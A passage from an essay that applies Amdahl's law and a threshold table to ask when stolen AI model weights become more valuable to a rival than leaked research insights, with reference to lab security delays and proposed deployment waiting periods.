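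The objection to air gaps holds as long as a rival learns more from the developer's people than it could from the developer's model. The degree of automation at which this stops being true follows from Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup from accelerating part of a process. If agents do a share *a* of research in almost no time and the rest takes as long as before, research runs 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating a quarter of the work this way makes research 1.33 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast.

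Combined with the formula for the theft in AI 2027, this gives a simple condition. Let *f* be the share of the leader's new insights that leaks, and *c* the thief's research speed as a fraction of the leader's when both use the same model. If the thief's own models are no help, stolen weights add more to its research than the leak does when:

**a > f ÷ c**

The table shows how much of research agents would have to do before the weights became the more valuable of the two.

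| Share of new insights that leaks | Thief as fast as the leader | Thief half as fast | Thief a tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | Never |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | Never |
| 50% | 50% | Never | Never |

The last column is consistent with the example of the 3,000 agents, in which the weights were worth far more than the recipe, because most of the gain there came from having a working model at all. The condition here concerns only new methods. Since 3,000 agents can't invent as many of these as 30,000, a thief running the smaller group would learn more from a modest leak from the larger one than from its own agents. A thief short of chips would want the weights in order to use the model, and the leak in order to keep up with research.

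A multiplier of 2.6 corresponds to an automated share of about 62%, and METR's range corresponds to a share between a third and three quarters. Anthropic's 26% is lower partly because it leaves out the time people save when AI only collaborates. At 62%, a rival half as fast as the leader would gain more from the weights than from leaks if less than 31% of the leader's new insights were leaking. Nobody outside the companies knows what percentage leaks, and the companies may not know either. If it is 10%, the weights had probably become more valuable than the leaks to such a rival by October 2026. If it is above 50%, as Aschenbrenner's description of the companies in 2024 would suggest, even full automation would not make the weights more valuable to that rival until the leaks slow down.

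Even then the recipe would be worth protecting, because a rival could use it to train its own model. The recipe would become nearly worthless to a thief who had the weights only if the model could build its successor without expert help, which means AL5 throughout the research process. Aschenbrenner thought that in that case stolen weights would erase a country's whole lead. No part of Anthropic's research was at that level in August 2026. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

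Anthropic already acts as if protecting its next weights is worth some delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to secure the weights better. The post notes that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date.

The assumptions used for AI 2027 are that the rival works at half the leader's speed and, without a theft, would get the model eight months later. Under those assumptions and with a multiplier of 2.6, a theft shortens the lead by about two and a half months. On that basis alone, a six-week delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of theft by more than about 55 percentage points. But Anthropic may expect the next model to speed up research much more, and it also wanted time to work on the model's alignment.

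According to the same post, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and it wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. That requirement would make isolation more important because a thief would not follow it. A thief that needed a month to get the stolen weights running could have the model doing research one to two months before the company that built it.
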